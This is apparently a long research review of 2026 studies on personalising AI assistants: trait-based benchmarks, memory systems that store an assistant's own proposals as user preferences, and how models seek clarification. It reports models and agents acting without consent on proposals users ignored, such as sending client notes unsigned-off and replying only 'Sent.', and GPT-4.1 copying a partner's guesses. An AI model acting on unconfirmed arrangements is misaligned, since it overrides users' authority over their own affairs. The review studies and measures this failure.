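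This gives the assistant some information to use in calculating whether to ask. Odds of 64 to 36 are about 1.8 to 1. If the assistant already puts the probability that she wants a thorough edit rather than a quick one at 90%, her score raises it to about 94%. In the earlier example, where a misunderstanding would waste ten minutes, the probability had to reach 95.8% before the assistant went ahead, so it should still ask her.

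Traits are better at predicting what people do on average. Each occasion has its own peculiarities, and these tend to cancel out over many occasions, while the influence of the trait remains. If a trait has a correlation of *r* with each choice, and the choices have nothing else in common, its correlation with the average of *n* choices is

*r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²).

With *r* = 0.2 and *n* = 25, this comes to about 0.71, so a score that explains 4% of the variation in a single choice explains about half of the variation in the average of 25. A personality score might therefore help a designer set a default for how detailed an assistant's answers should be over several months. The score is weakest at predicting a single choice, such as what a user means by "clean up" this morning.

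### What language models do with traits

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can use personality to infer what somebody wants. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,200 pairs of preferences and questions, with four possible answers to each question. In one example, a user who only enjoys live music from a standing area close to the stage asks how to get tickets for a city festival. The right answer is a pass for the pit in front of the stage, and the wrong answers include a reserved seat in the grandstand and a quiet VIP lounge.

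The researchers gave the model five of the user's preferences, leaving out the one that would give away the answer, to see whether it could work out what the user would want here. In one condition, the five preferences expressed a mixture of traits, and in another, they all expressed the same trait as the right answer, which is extraversion in the festival example. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

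| Model | No preferences | Five preferences, mixed traits | Five preferences, same trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 25.75% | 29.25% | 63.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.75% | 29.50% | 88.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.50% | 63.50% | 97.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.00% | 61.50% | 99.25% |

Models much weaker than today's can evidently make this inference when someone has sorted the preferences for them, but real histories aren't sorted. Gemma's accuracy was only 30.25% when a standard retrieval system chose which preferences to show it. Zhao and colleagues then trained the retriever to group statements by trait instead of topic, which raised accuracy to 43%.

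The five preferences are statements of taste, so a high score in the last column does not show that a personality score would have been enough. A further test came closer to showing this by giving the models only the user's traits, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 97.75%. But the researchers also replaced the text of each answer with its trait scores, so the model only had to find the answer whose scores best matched the user's, without working out what an extravert might want from a festival.

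Zhao and colleagues also had Gemma infer the trait from a preference, which an assistant would have to do if the user had not taken a test. Gemma was right 54.5% of the time overall. It did much better with people high on a trait than with people low on one, for whom its accuracy was between 0% and 40%. The researchers suspect that training made the model reluctant to describe users in unflattering terms, such as disorganized or disagreeable. They ran this test on only one small model, so the problem may be less severe in others.

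*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) made the inference harder by separating what the model knows about the user from what it has to decide. The benchmark has 3,504 synthetic personas and 12,239 generated conversations. Each persona comes with two to four past chats about work and leisure. In the first task, the user describes an upsetting event, and the model must give advice based on one of eight ways of handling emotions, such as problem solving, distraction or reappraisal (looking at the event differently). The right one depends on both the event and the user's most prominent Big Five trait. In the second task, the model must decide whether the user's job fits their leisure interests. The job fits in half the cases.

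The researchers compared several ways of using the past chats. The table shows each method's accuracy on 128 test cases, averaged over six models.

| Method | Right way of handling emotions | Does the job fit the interests? |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 21.48% | 50.00% |
| All past chats in the prompt | 18.36% | 60.81% |
| A summary of the past chats | 24.22% | 62.24% |
| Passages retrieved by shared words | 21.48% | 55.47% |
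| Passages retrieved by similar meaning | 22.66% | 55.73% |
| Further training on the benchmark's examples | 17.97% | 83.98% |

In the first task, the best method was less than three percentage points better than using no information about the user. The models with further training wrote replies whose wording was closest to the reference answers, but they were the worst at choosing the approach that suited the user.

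Jiang and colleagues came close to testing what a personality score would add when they gave two of the trained models the user's trait directly, instead of having them infer it from the chats. Accuracy rose by two to four percentage points, from 18.75% to 21.09% for one model and from 17.97% to 21.88% for the other. When the researchers instead inserted a sentence in which the user stated a preferred approach, both models scored 100%, a gain of about eighty points.

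The models did much better when the researchers trained them on worked examples that spelled out which approach went with which trait. They had struggled mainly because they did not know these pairings, which the benchmark's answers depended on. It therefore matters where the pairings came from.

### Who decided what an extravert wants

Jiang and colleagues themselves connected personality traits to ways of handling emotions in their benchmark. They started from a published meta-analysis, which found correlations of varying direction and strength between the Big Five traits and these approaches, and deliberately simplified them into clear-cut rules. The right answer is either avoidance or suppression for all 713 personas who are high in neuroticism, and for no others. A correlation of 0.2 would make these two approaches somewhat more common among such people, but the benchmark rules out the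 other six approaches for them entirely.

The rules also assume that people want what they tend to do. Someone who usually avoids her problems may turn to an assistant because avoiding them has stopped working. Even a perfect correlation between neuroticism and avoidance would not show that she wants advice on how to avoid things.

PACIFIC has a similar limitation. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the preferences, questions and answers around chosen traits. For their evaluation set, they required the right answer to express the same trait as the preference, and the wrong answers not to express it clearly. The high scores therefore show that models can recover a rule the researchers built into the data. The benchmark can't include people whose preferences depart from their traits for other reasons, such as an extravert who prefers the reserved seat because of a bad knee.

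A second test by Zhao and colleagues reduces this worry a little. It used PrefEval, an older set of synthetic preferences that other researchers built without focusing on personality. Accuracy was 67.5% with five preferences of mixed traits and 82.5% with five that shared the right answer's trait, so sorting by trait helped even on this set. But the users are still invented, and a trait label may partly reflect more ordinary similarities between preferences, such as a dislike of crowds.

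The only evidence from real people in either paper on whether a profile predicts what a person understands or wants comes from 15 annotators who took a personality test for PACIFIC. They received questions that matched their own strongest trait and reported preferring the intended answer 91% of the time. But nobody gave the same questions to people who were low on that trait. If introverts had also preferred the answers intended for extraverts, extraversion could not explain the choice.

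Zhao and colleagues argue that the four answers are equally attractive to someone who doesn't know the user's preference, because Gemma did no better than chance when it wasn't given the preference. But GPT-4o-mini chose the intended answer half the time without being given any preferences, so some of the intended answers must be easy to pick for reasons unrelated to the user. This could have influenced the annotators too.

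Neither benchmark can show how well a trait score predicts what a real user wants, because both are designed so that the prediction is true. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own rules, which they call "weak priors" for when the user has not stated a preference or given related evidence. They add that the rules should not override what users say directly.

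## Whether assistants separate what they remember from what users agreed to

Jiang and colleagues advise that a trait should not override what users say directly, but this is only useful if the assistant knows what users said. An assistant that remembers past conversations can confuse its own suggestions with the user's words, because the transcripts contain both. Suppose it once offered to remove prices from everything Maya sends to suppliers, and she replied by asking when Thursday's meeting was. If its memory now contains "Maya wants prices removed from supplier documents", it may treat its own idea as her instruction the next time she says "clean up".

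### How a remembered fact reaches the next conversation

A typical memory system writes, retrieves and uses short statements about the user. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes the steps in Mem0, a widely used open-source system. After a conversation, a language model extracts facts that seem worth keeping. The model compares each fact with the five most similar stored entries, then adds it, updates or deletes an old entry, or does nothing. When the user later asks a question, the system finds the five entries closest to it in meaning and puts them in the prompt. Many deployed assistants skip this search and put the whole list in the prompt, according to *PersistBench* (2026).

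None of these steps requires the system to record who first suggested something or how the other party replied.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about users who obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that", and ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked.

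The researchers report that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what users wrote. This figure seems to be the average share of an entry's words that occur anywhere in the user's history, which is a weak test. In a better test, a model judged whether each entry followed from that history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased there, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

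Another user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to something more interesting. The saved entry lists the new occupation as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message did not mention that job, so it probably came from ChatGPT. The judging model also saw earlier memory entries in the history, so an idea that began with ChatGPT could count as support for a later entry.

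### One proposal and five replies

In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants keep their own proposals apart from what users have agreed to. In their opening example, an assistant proposes to decline all future cold sales pitches without asking the user each time. In one version the user accepts, and in the other the user changes the subject. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it directly in the first version and ask the user in the second.

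If a memory system records the arrangement but not the user's reply, it will store the same instruction both times, and the assistant cannot tell the two users apart. Knowing that the user dislikes sales pitches would not help, because someone can find them tiresome and still want to see each one before the assistant turns it down.

The benchmark has 160 such scenarios, each in five versions. The table shows the versions of one scenario, in which the assistant proposes to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free, and a coworker later invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening.

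| Version | What the user does about the proposal | What the assistant should do about the drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Says, "Perfect, make that the default going forward." | Accept the invitation |
| Ignored | Asks how to get grass stains out of jeans | Ask the user |
| Never made | Has nothing to answer | Ask the user |
| Revised | Accepts, but later tells the assistant to ask before replying | Ask the user |
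| Limited | Accepts only for friends from painting class | Ask the user, since a coworker is outside the limit |

Chen and colleagues spread the scenarios over invented conversation histories, each with 18 sessions covering two to five months. The 160 scenarios, each in five versions, make 800 test cases. Another 274 cases test situations inside the user's limit, such as an invitation from a painting-class friend. Two people who did not know the study's hypotheses agreed with the intended action 88% of the time. The share of cases in which they judged that the assistant should act without asking was 83 percentage points higher when the user had accepted a proposal than when the user had ignored it.

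The main score, sensitivity, compares the accepted and ignored versions:

Sensitivity = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(accepted*ᵢ*) × *s*(ignored*ᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of pairs, and *s* is 1 if the assistant does the right thing and 0 if it doesn't. Because the formula multiplies the two results, the assistant earns a point only if it acts in the accepted version and asks in the ignored one. An assistant that always acts or always asks scores zero. The researchers count only pairs in which no single action would be right both times. A second score, contextual selectivity, does the same for limited acceptance, where the assistant has to act inside the limit and ask outside it.

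### How the assistants scored

The researchers combined four memory systems with four language models. They also tested each model with no memory and with the full text of the earlier conversations. The table shows sensitivity.

| Model | No memory | Full history | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
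| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

A model with no memory receives the same request in both versions, so it can only get a pair right if its behavior happens to vary between runs. Qwen still got 10% of pairs right without memory. It scored within three points of that with three of the four memory systems, so those scores mean little. Contextual selectivity was somewhat better, ranging from 0.00 to 0.38 across the memory systems.

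The same systems did well on ordinary memory tests. With Qwen, MemOS scored 0.75 on a test of whether an assistant uses the latest version of a fact, and LangMem scored 0.75 on a test of changing preferences. The stricter paired scoring explains only part of the gap, because an assistant that was right 75% of the time on each half of a pair, independently, would still get about 56% of pairs right.

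### Where the user's reply gets lost

Chen and colleagues traced the errors to the three steps of the memory system. The writing step caused 46% of LangMem's errors, more than any other step. In one case, the assistant suggested buying audiobooks read by the author instead of a celebrity, and the user responded by asking when her passport expired. LangMem stored that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later acted on that memory without asking her.

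With A-Mem, most errors (55%) came from retrieval. In 94% of pairs, the stored notes showed whether the user had accepted, but the entries that reached the model never showed this. A search for notes about sales pitches is unlikely to find a reply like "yes, do that", because the reply doesn't mention sales pitches. In conversation, such a reply is clear because it comes straight after what it answers, but a system that stores the reply separately can lose that connection.

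Models also ignored evidence they had been given. When they had the full history, 71% of their errors came in cases where it showed how the user had responded. One assistant proposed sending market notes to clients as soon as they were drafted, with no sign-off, and the user replied by asking about the next Warriors home game. When the user later mentioned that a note was drafted, all four models sent it to the client, and GPT-5.4-mini reported only "Sent." Another user agreed to video "for calls with Leah only", but three of the four models then set up a video call with the user's editor, Priya.

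The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with their own memory systems. Turning memory on made the agents act on more of the ignored proposals, by 14 percentage points for Hermes and 11 for OpenJarvis when both ran on Qwen. It also reduced unnecessary requests for confirmation, by 24 points for Hermes and 12 for OpenJarvis.

When the agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. Multiplying this rate by the share of ignored proposals they kept gives about 19% to 63% of all ignored proposals recorded this way, depending on the agent and the model.

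### Recording whether the user agreed

The simplest remedy is to store the user's response with the proposal. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the models correct notes in place of a real memory system. With notes that contained only the assistant's proposals, Qwen's sensitivity was 0.09 and DeepSeek's was 0.07. When the notes also showed whether the user had accepted them, Qwen's rose to 0.34 and DeepSeek's to 0.41, while Gemini's stayed near zero.

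Letting DeepSeek reason before acting made little difference when the notes contained only proposals (0.04 without reasoning, 0.07 with it). When the notes also included the user's response, reasoning raised its score from 0.43 to 0.73. Better reasoning evidently helps most when the assistant has a clear record.

Other recent memory designs keep the source of each entry. *Eywa* (2026) describes a system that stores the original conversation and checks every extracted fact against it, and *Propose, Verify, Commit* (2026) describes one that checks each update against the message it came from. These checks should catch many invented facts, but "I'll decline cold sales pitches from now on" does appear in the conversation, so checking the words alone would not expose the error. The system also has to record who said them and what the other party answered.

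Chen and colleagues' own remedy, the Grounding Layer, does this and also checks actions before the assistant takes them. It has three parts:

- A ledger lists each arrangement with its proposer, its limits, the supporting dialogue and a status. The status can be pending, confirmed, limited in scope, revised or rejected, and a proposal stays pending until the user accepts it.
- A gate compares each consequential action with the ledger and blocks those that need the user's confirmation.
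- A final check searches the original conversation for proposals or changes that the ledger may have missed.

The ledger resembles Traum's states of grounding, except that it tracks consent instead of understanding.

The Grounding Layer raised sensitivity in all ten combinations of model and memory tested. When the models had the full history, DeepSeek's sensitivity went up from 0.06 to 0.56, and Qwen's went up from 0.13 to 0.49. With LangMem, the share of relevant cases in which the model took unauthorized actions fell from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. Despite these large gains, the best configuration still got more than four in ten pairs wrong.

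It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the ledger. The researchers tested a version that had the same rules and could consult the original conversation, but kept no ledger. With MemOS, this version raised Qwen's sensitivity from 0.13 to 0.36, and the full Grounding Layer raised it to 0.41, which was not a significant further gain. DeepSeek's sensitivity rose from 0.21 to 0.27 without the ledger and to 0.44 with the full layer, and the second increase was significant (p = 0.029). The ledger's categories also closely match the versions in the benchmark, so it may do less well with conversations that fit those categories less neatly.

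### Agreement and understanding in the benchmark

The study takes its vocabulary from Clark and Brennan, but it measures agreement, whereas acceptance in Clark's sense requires only evidence of understanding. A user who answers the sales-pitch proposal with a question about laundry may have understood the proposal and not want it, or may not have read it. A user who says "make that the default" shows both understanding and agreement. The two versions therefore differ in evidence of both, and the right action depends on whether the user agreed.

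When an assistant asks after an ignored proposal, the first five versions can't show whether it noticed the missing consent or only the missing reply. A sixth version could, by having the user reply without consenting. The user might say, "I see how that would save time, but let me think about it." This is good evidence that the user understood the proposal, but it doesn't give permission, so the assistant should still ask.

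A profile that a user can read and edit might give her and the assistant some common ground, but an entry that says they agreed on something is misleading if she never agreed to it. She may not notice the error, because the entry describes a conversation that did take place.

The paper's abstract also warns that "more complete user information" can make assistants carry out more ignored proposals. The information in question was the text of the assistant's own proposals. When the researchers added it to Mem0's entries, the share of ignored proposals that Qwen carried out rose from 26% to 53%. When they added the user's response as well, the share fell to 29%. The experiment therefore shows the danger of storing proposals without the replies. It did not test the effect of adding profile details such as Maya's conscientiousness score, which contains no proposal that the assistant could mistake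 for an instruction.

The choice of models also limits the result. All four models were small or fast versions, and the researchers turned off DeepSeek's reasoning except in a separate comparison. Stronger models may do considerably better, though turning reasoning on raised DeepSeek's sensitivity with the full history only from 0.06 to 0.16.

The researchers also scored strictly, counting it as an error when an assistant acted on an ignored proposal, even if it told the user what it had assumed. Most of the human annotators' disagreements concerned such cases. Under a more lenient rule, Hermes with Qwen improved from 0.21 to 0.37. But it acted only ten percentage points more often after an acceptance than after an ignored proposal, and that difference is the same under either rule.

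### Users who go along without saying so

Real users seldom answer a proposal as clearly as the users in the benchmark do. Chen and colleagues used language models to find and classify 395 proposals in a sample of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| User's response | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Goes along with the proposal without explicitly agreeing | 41.3% |
| Does not respond to it | 24.3% |
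| Changes it | 21.5% |
| Explicitly accepts it | 7.3% |
| Rejects it | 3.5% |
| Accepts it within limits | 2.0% |

The two versions that determine sensitivity, explicit acceptance and no response, together cover less than a third of these cases.

To study the most common response, the researchers rewrote 40 of their scenarios. In one, the assistant proposes to register the user for in-person sessions. In the original version, the user replies, "Yes, exactly. Always do that for me." In the new version, the user says, "Email me the schedule and the address." By Traum's test, this reply is fairly strong evidence that the user understood, because it would make little sense if the assistant had not mentioned the sessions. It also suggests that the user is happy to attend this time, but it doesn't show whether the assistant should choose in-person sessions next month.

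DeepSeek later acted without asking in 43% of cases after users explicitly accepted a proposal, compared with 31% both after they went along with it and after they did not respond. The researchers did not label either acting or asking as correct, since a reply can authorize the immediate task without creating a standing arrangement. LangMem turned the proposal into a general preference in 79% of the entries it kept after users went along with it, and in 77% of those it kept after no response. Treating these two cases alike may sometimes lead to the right action, but the stored entries suggest that the action does not result from a careful reading of the conversation.

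### What users of deployed agents can see and correct

Assistants with this kind of memory now act for ordinary customers. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched personal agents called dots in September 2026 and extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month in December. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how the user likes to work.

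In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new version of ChatGPT's memory. A background process combines information from many conversations and keeps it up to date, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore". OpenAI evaluates the system on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. These goals resemble the ordinary tests on which MemOS and LangMem scored 0.75. A system could meet all of them and still store some of its own suggestions as the user's preferences. Chen and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's memory, so their figures don't measure how often this happens in ChatGPT.

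Users separately control which actions a dot can take on its own, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules" and a separate check before a dot acts. A rule the user wrote is much better evidence of agreement than an entry the system inferred. But it covers only arrangements the user thought to write down, and the sales-pitch proposal came up in the middle of a conversation. Running the five versions of that conversation on a dot would show whether its check detects the difference.

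OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can also edit a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and that a list of sources may appear below a personalized answer. But the summary can leave out details, and the list may not include everything that shaped the answer. Maya might therefore find nothing about prices in her summary even though a remembered suggestion still affects her supplier reports.

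Deleting the conversation may not help Maya either, because a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. If she deletes the chat in which the assistant offered to remove prices, the entry about her wanting them removed could survive, and she would have deleted the only record that she never answered the offer.

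## How assistants seek and give evidence of understanding

An assistant with a false memory about Maya's prices could still avoid a mistake by asking her before deleting them. So how much a profile matters depends partly on how often assistants check with the user. A good profile mainly saves the user some questions if the assistant checks often. An assistant that hardly ever checks may rely on the profile to interpret an unclear request, and it won't find out when the profile is wrong.

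To study how assistants seek and give evidence of understanding, researchers first counted questions and acknowledgments. More recently, they have given people and models joint tasks that go wrong when the partners misunderstand each other. The newest models in these studies came out in late 2025, well before the ones people use now.

### Counting questions and acknowledgments

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared GPT-3.5 with people in three kinds of typed conversation: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade somebody to give to charity. They took 100 recorded conversations of each kind. Wherever the supporter, teacher or persuader had written a message, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the message instead. GPT-4 then checked both versions for three acts:

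- Clarifying questions. When a student says she leads her class, like a president or mayor, her teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?"
- Follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood. A supporter asks a man whose friends are upset that he is leaving whether he is happy about the new job.
- Acknowledgments, such as "I see". The researchers counted only messages that did nothing else.

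The table shows how often each act occurred, with GPT-3.5 first and people second.

| Act | Emotional support | English lessons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 10.8% / 27.9% | 11.6% / 12.0% | 1.7% / 8.2% |
| Acknowledgment | 1.1% / 12.9% | 5.7% / 16.6% | 1.8% / 6.1% |
| Clarifying question | 0% / 3.1% | 0.6% / 3.8% | 0% / 0.3% |

The researchers report that GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain these acts. This figure seems to be the mean of the reductions for the three acts. They report a 64% reduction for follow-ups, but the rates in the table work out to about 48%, so the 77.5% average may be too high. The relative gap in clarifying questions is wide, though people rarely asked them either.

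A question is only useful where something is unclear, so the researchers also measured whether GPT-3.5 used each act in the same places as people did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, it scored about 11 for follow-ups and acknowledgments and 0.2 for clarifying questions. Two people scored about 37.5 against each other in the emotional-support conversations. People can evidently disagree reasonably about when to ask, but GPT-3.5 fell well short of the human level of agreement.

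Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not solve this problem. With the new instructions, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support messages, 1.5 times the rate of human supporters. It also began to ask clarifying questions, but it placed them slightly worse than chance.

### How training can discourage questions

Shaikh and colleagues traced part of the problem to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to produce the kind that judges prefer. They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. Training on examples of instructions and answers did not change how well it matched people's timing, but preference training steadily worsened the match for all three acts.

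After preference training, Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions, but it acknowledged more often (in 19% of messages, up from 12%) and asked slightly more clarifying questions. Its timing of these acts got worse. In a second set of models, which other researchers had trained on real human preferences, the acts also became less frequent.

The preference data may explain this. In the set used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A judge who sees only one turn compares a finished answer with a question that has not yet led to anything. The judge sees the effort a question requires but not the later loss it prevents, though the rule for when to ask weighs both.

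### Who clears up misunderstandings in real conversations

Those comparisons put a model into conversations between people. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied people using an assistant for their own purposes. The researchers analyzed logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, both of which ran on OpenAI models, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labeled each turn using a longer list of acts.

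| What the act does | Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Builds on what the parties have understood | Acknowledgment | "I understand." |
| | Follow-up | "Can you make it longer?" |
| Reduces doubt about what somebody meant | Clarification | "Do you want a story or a plan to write one?" |
| | Overresponse | The assistant supplies a plan as well as the story |
| Deals with a misunderstanding | Repair | "Just give me the story, nothing else." |
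| | Reformulation | The user puts the same request in other words |
| | Restart | The user leaves and begins again with the same request |

Users made most of the effort to clear up misunderstandings. Repairs and reformulations made up about 23% of their turns with AI assistants, compared with about 7% with a human assistant. Among returning WildChat users, 10.7% of sessions restarted something they had tried in the previous half hour.

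According to the abstract, models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. This figure compares AI assistants, which clarified in 2% of their turns, with the users in the same conversations, who clarified in 6% of theirs. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the gap comes partly from the difference between users and assistants, not only from the difference between people and machines. The MultiWOZ tasks were different, so the matching rates do not show that the models asked often enough.

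AI and human assistants differed much more in other ways. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, while human assistants did so in 5%. An assistant that is unsure whether Maya wants a short report or a corrected one can avoid asking by sending both, but then she has to read both.

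Users were also more likely to address a misunderstanding if their previous turn had addressed one. In WildChat, the chance was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% after such a turn. In Bing Chat, it was 8% and 32%. One misunderstanding may lead to another, but a difficult request could also cause both, and the logs are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### A benchmark that rewards asking at the right time

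Shaikh and colleagues turned 1,740 opening messages from WildChat into a benchmark called RIFTS. They trained a small model to predict, from the opening message alone, how the user would continue, and kept the messages on which its predictions were both confident and correct. An assistant scores a point in one of three ways:

- It asks a follow-up question where the user would probably have built on the answer.
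- It asks a clarifying question where the user would probably have had to clarify or correct something.
- It just answers where the user would probably have done neither.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus all scored between 24% and 27%. An assistant that never asked a question would score about the same, because about a quarter of the messages need no question. The models behaved much like such an assistant. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on 2% of the rest.

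It is less certain whether the assistants should have asked for clarification. One message that supposedly needs it is "What causes tailbone pain?", and a user might be glad of a list of common causes before any questions. RIFTS counts such a list as a failure, however little time it would waste. In RIFTS, the correct response also depends on what users did after receiving answers from older GPT models, and those answers might have been poor for other reasons.

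The researchers raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54% by giving it such predictions as hints about when to ask and which type of question to use. Some of the gain may only reflect agreement between the predictor that gave these hints and the one that helped define the right answers, since both were trained in the same way. The result still shows that a small model can ask questions readily when another system signals when to ask.

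### Matching baskets with GPT-5.2

The number of questions an assistant asks does not show whether it understood the replies. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested this with vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text. The team, which includes Susan Brennan, adapted Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's Tangram task. A director typed descriptions of 12 basket pictures, and a matcher had to pick them out of 16 and put them in the director's order. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets in different orders. GPT-5.2 had access to the whole written conversation, but the researchers turned off its reasoning to make it reply quickly.

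The table shows accuracy in the first round and the average change per round after that. An asterisk marks changes that were statistically significant.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in total words | Change in words describing baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 32 | 80% | +4.0* | −75* | −37* |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3* | +11 | −2 |
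| GPT-5.2 directs a person | 17 | 85% | −15.3* | −25 | −37* |
| A person directs GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 | −129 | −32* |

Pairs of people became more accurate while using fewer words, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs would have expected. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent". Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies started out more accurate than the human pairs, but their accuracy had fallen to 77% by the fourth round. They used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and didn't use fewer in later rounds.

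When GPT-5.2 directed a person, its descriptions got shorter, mostly after the first round. But it kept introducing new words for baskets the two had already matched, and accuracy fell steeply. As in Catchpole's experiment, shorter descriptions alone are therefore poor evidence of common ground. Some of the people asked GPT-5.2 clarifying questions at first, then seemed to decide this was pointless and gave up.

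Part of the fall in accuracy occurred because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round. A matcher who understood such a description perfectly would still put the basket in the wrong place.

Reasoning may also help. When Zeng and colleagues turned it on for pairs of GPT-5.2 models, fourth-round accuracy was 92% at the low and medium settings and 100% at high. They note that accuracy did not rise steadily, but pairs that start at 92% or 100% have little room to improve. These figures are rough because they ran each setting no more than twice. The messages stayed long and repetitive, so the pairs still did not reduce their effort the way people do with shared names.

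Pairs of different models also had trouble. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had fallen to 50% by the fourth round, whichever model directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 finished at 63% when Claude directed and 8% when GPT-5.2 did. These pairings also had at most two runs each.

Pairs of the same model have done better in an easier setting. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2026) in which pairs identified Tangram figures over 50 rounds. The partners could not converse, but after each choice they learned whether it was right. Pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate and more consistent in their wording. Mixed pairs did poorly, even when the researchers told the model to be concise and write more like a person. A model may therefore be able to agree on names with a partner that writes as it does, but this would not help a user like Maya much.

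### Solving a puzzle with GPT-4.1

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a task closer to Clark and Krych's Lego experiment. A helper saw a pattern of four tiles and told a worker which tiles to use and where to put them. The worker had 24 tiles, many of them similar. After a practice round, forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1, half of them as helper and half as worker. In half the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress. The four relevant tiles were the same every time, so the partners could have agreed on short names for them.

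Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's tiles (*p* < 0.001). They did not improve significantly with practice in either condition.

Clark and Krych's partners made up for a hidden view by talking more, but pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 used about as many words without the pictures as with them (*p* = 0.65). When the person was helping GPT-4.1, both sides asked for clarification and corrected misunderstandings less often without the pictures, even though they needed to do so more.

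Human helpers used fewer words from puzzle to puzzle only when they could see the tiles, whereas GPT-4.1 did so only when it couldn't see them. The researchers attribute GPT-4.1's shorter messages to a lack of checking rather than to shared names, as it kept writing phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

People adapted to GPT-4.1 more than it adapted to them. When it was the worker, its messages mentioned ID numbers it needed to move the tiles. Some helpers adopted these and wrote instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This gave the pair a short, exact name for each tile, but the helper had to remember the numbers or ask for a list.

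The experiment did not pair people with each other, so the comparison with human conversation relies on older studies that used different materials. Each combination of role and view had only ten participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement with practice.

### Confirmations that confirm very little

GPT-5.2 often produced the right words in the basket task. As matcher, it usually repeated the director's whole description and reported which slot it had put the basket in, whereas a person would type "got it". In some cases, one copy of the model asked for confirmation, the other corrected the misunderstanding, and the first still chose the wrong basket.

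Between people, "got it" is informative because they usually say something else when they haven't understood. A language model can learn from text that a confirmation tends to follow an instruction, and then write a confirmation whether or not it has picked out the right basket. Poelitz and colleagues similarly warn that a model can repeat a partner's words without any shared plan or goal. In some basket sessions, every turn ended with a confirmation question, so the questions gave no hint of which turns were unclear.

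Users' questions can also fail. One person in the puzzle study placed a tile and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the current progress and went on to the next tile. It could have asked what the person had placed and where.

Success at a task does not prove understanding. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of identical models play a game in which each player sees three photographs and has to work out which ones the other player also has. Pairs of GPT-4.1 averaged 15.0 points out of 18, close to the human average of 16.6. But GPT-4.1 tended to copy its partner's guesses, which raised its score whenever the same answers happened to be right for both players. People scored almost the same whether or not the answers coincided. People also used 338 words in 74 turns per game, while GPT-4.1 used 800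 words in about 15 turns.

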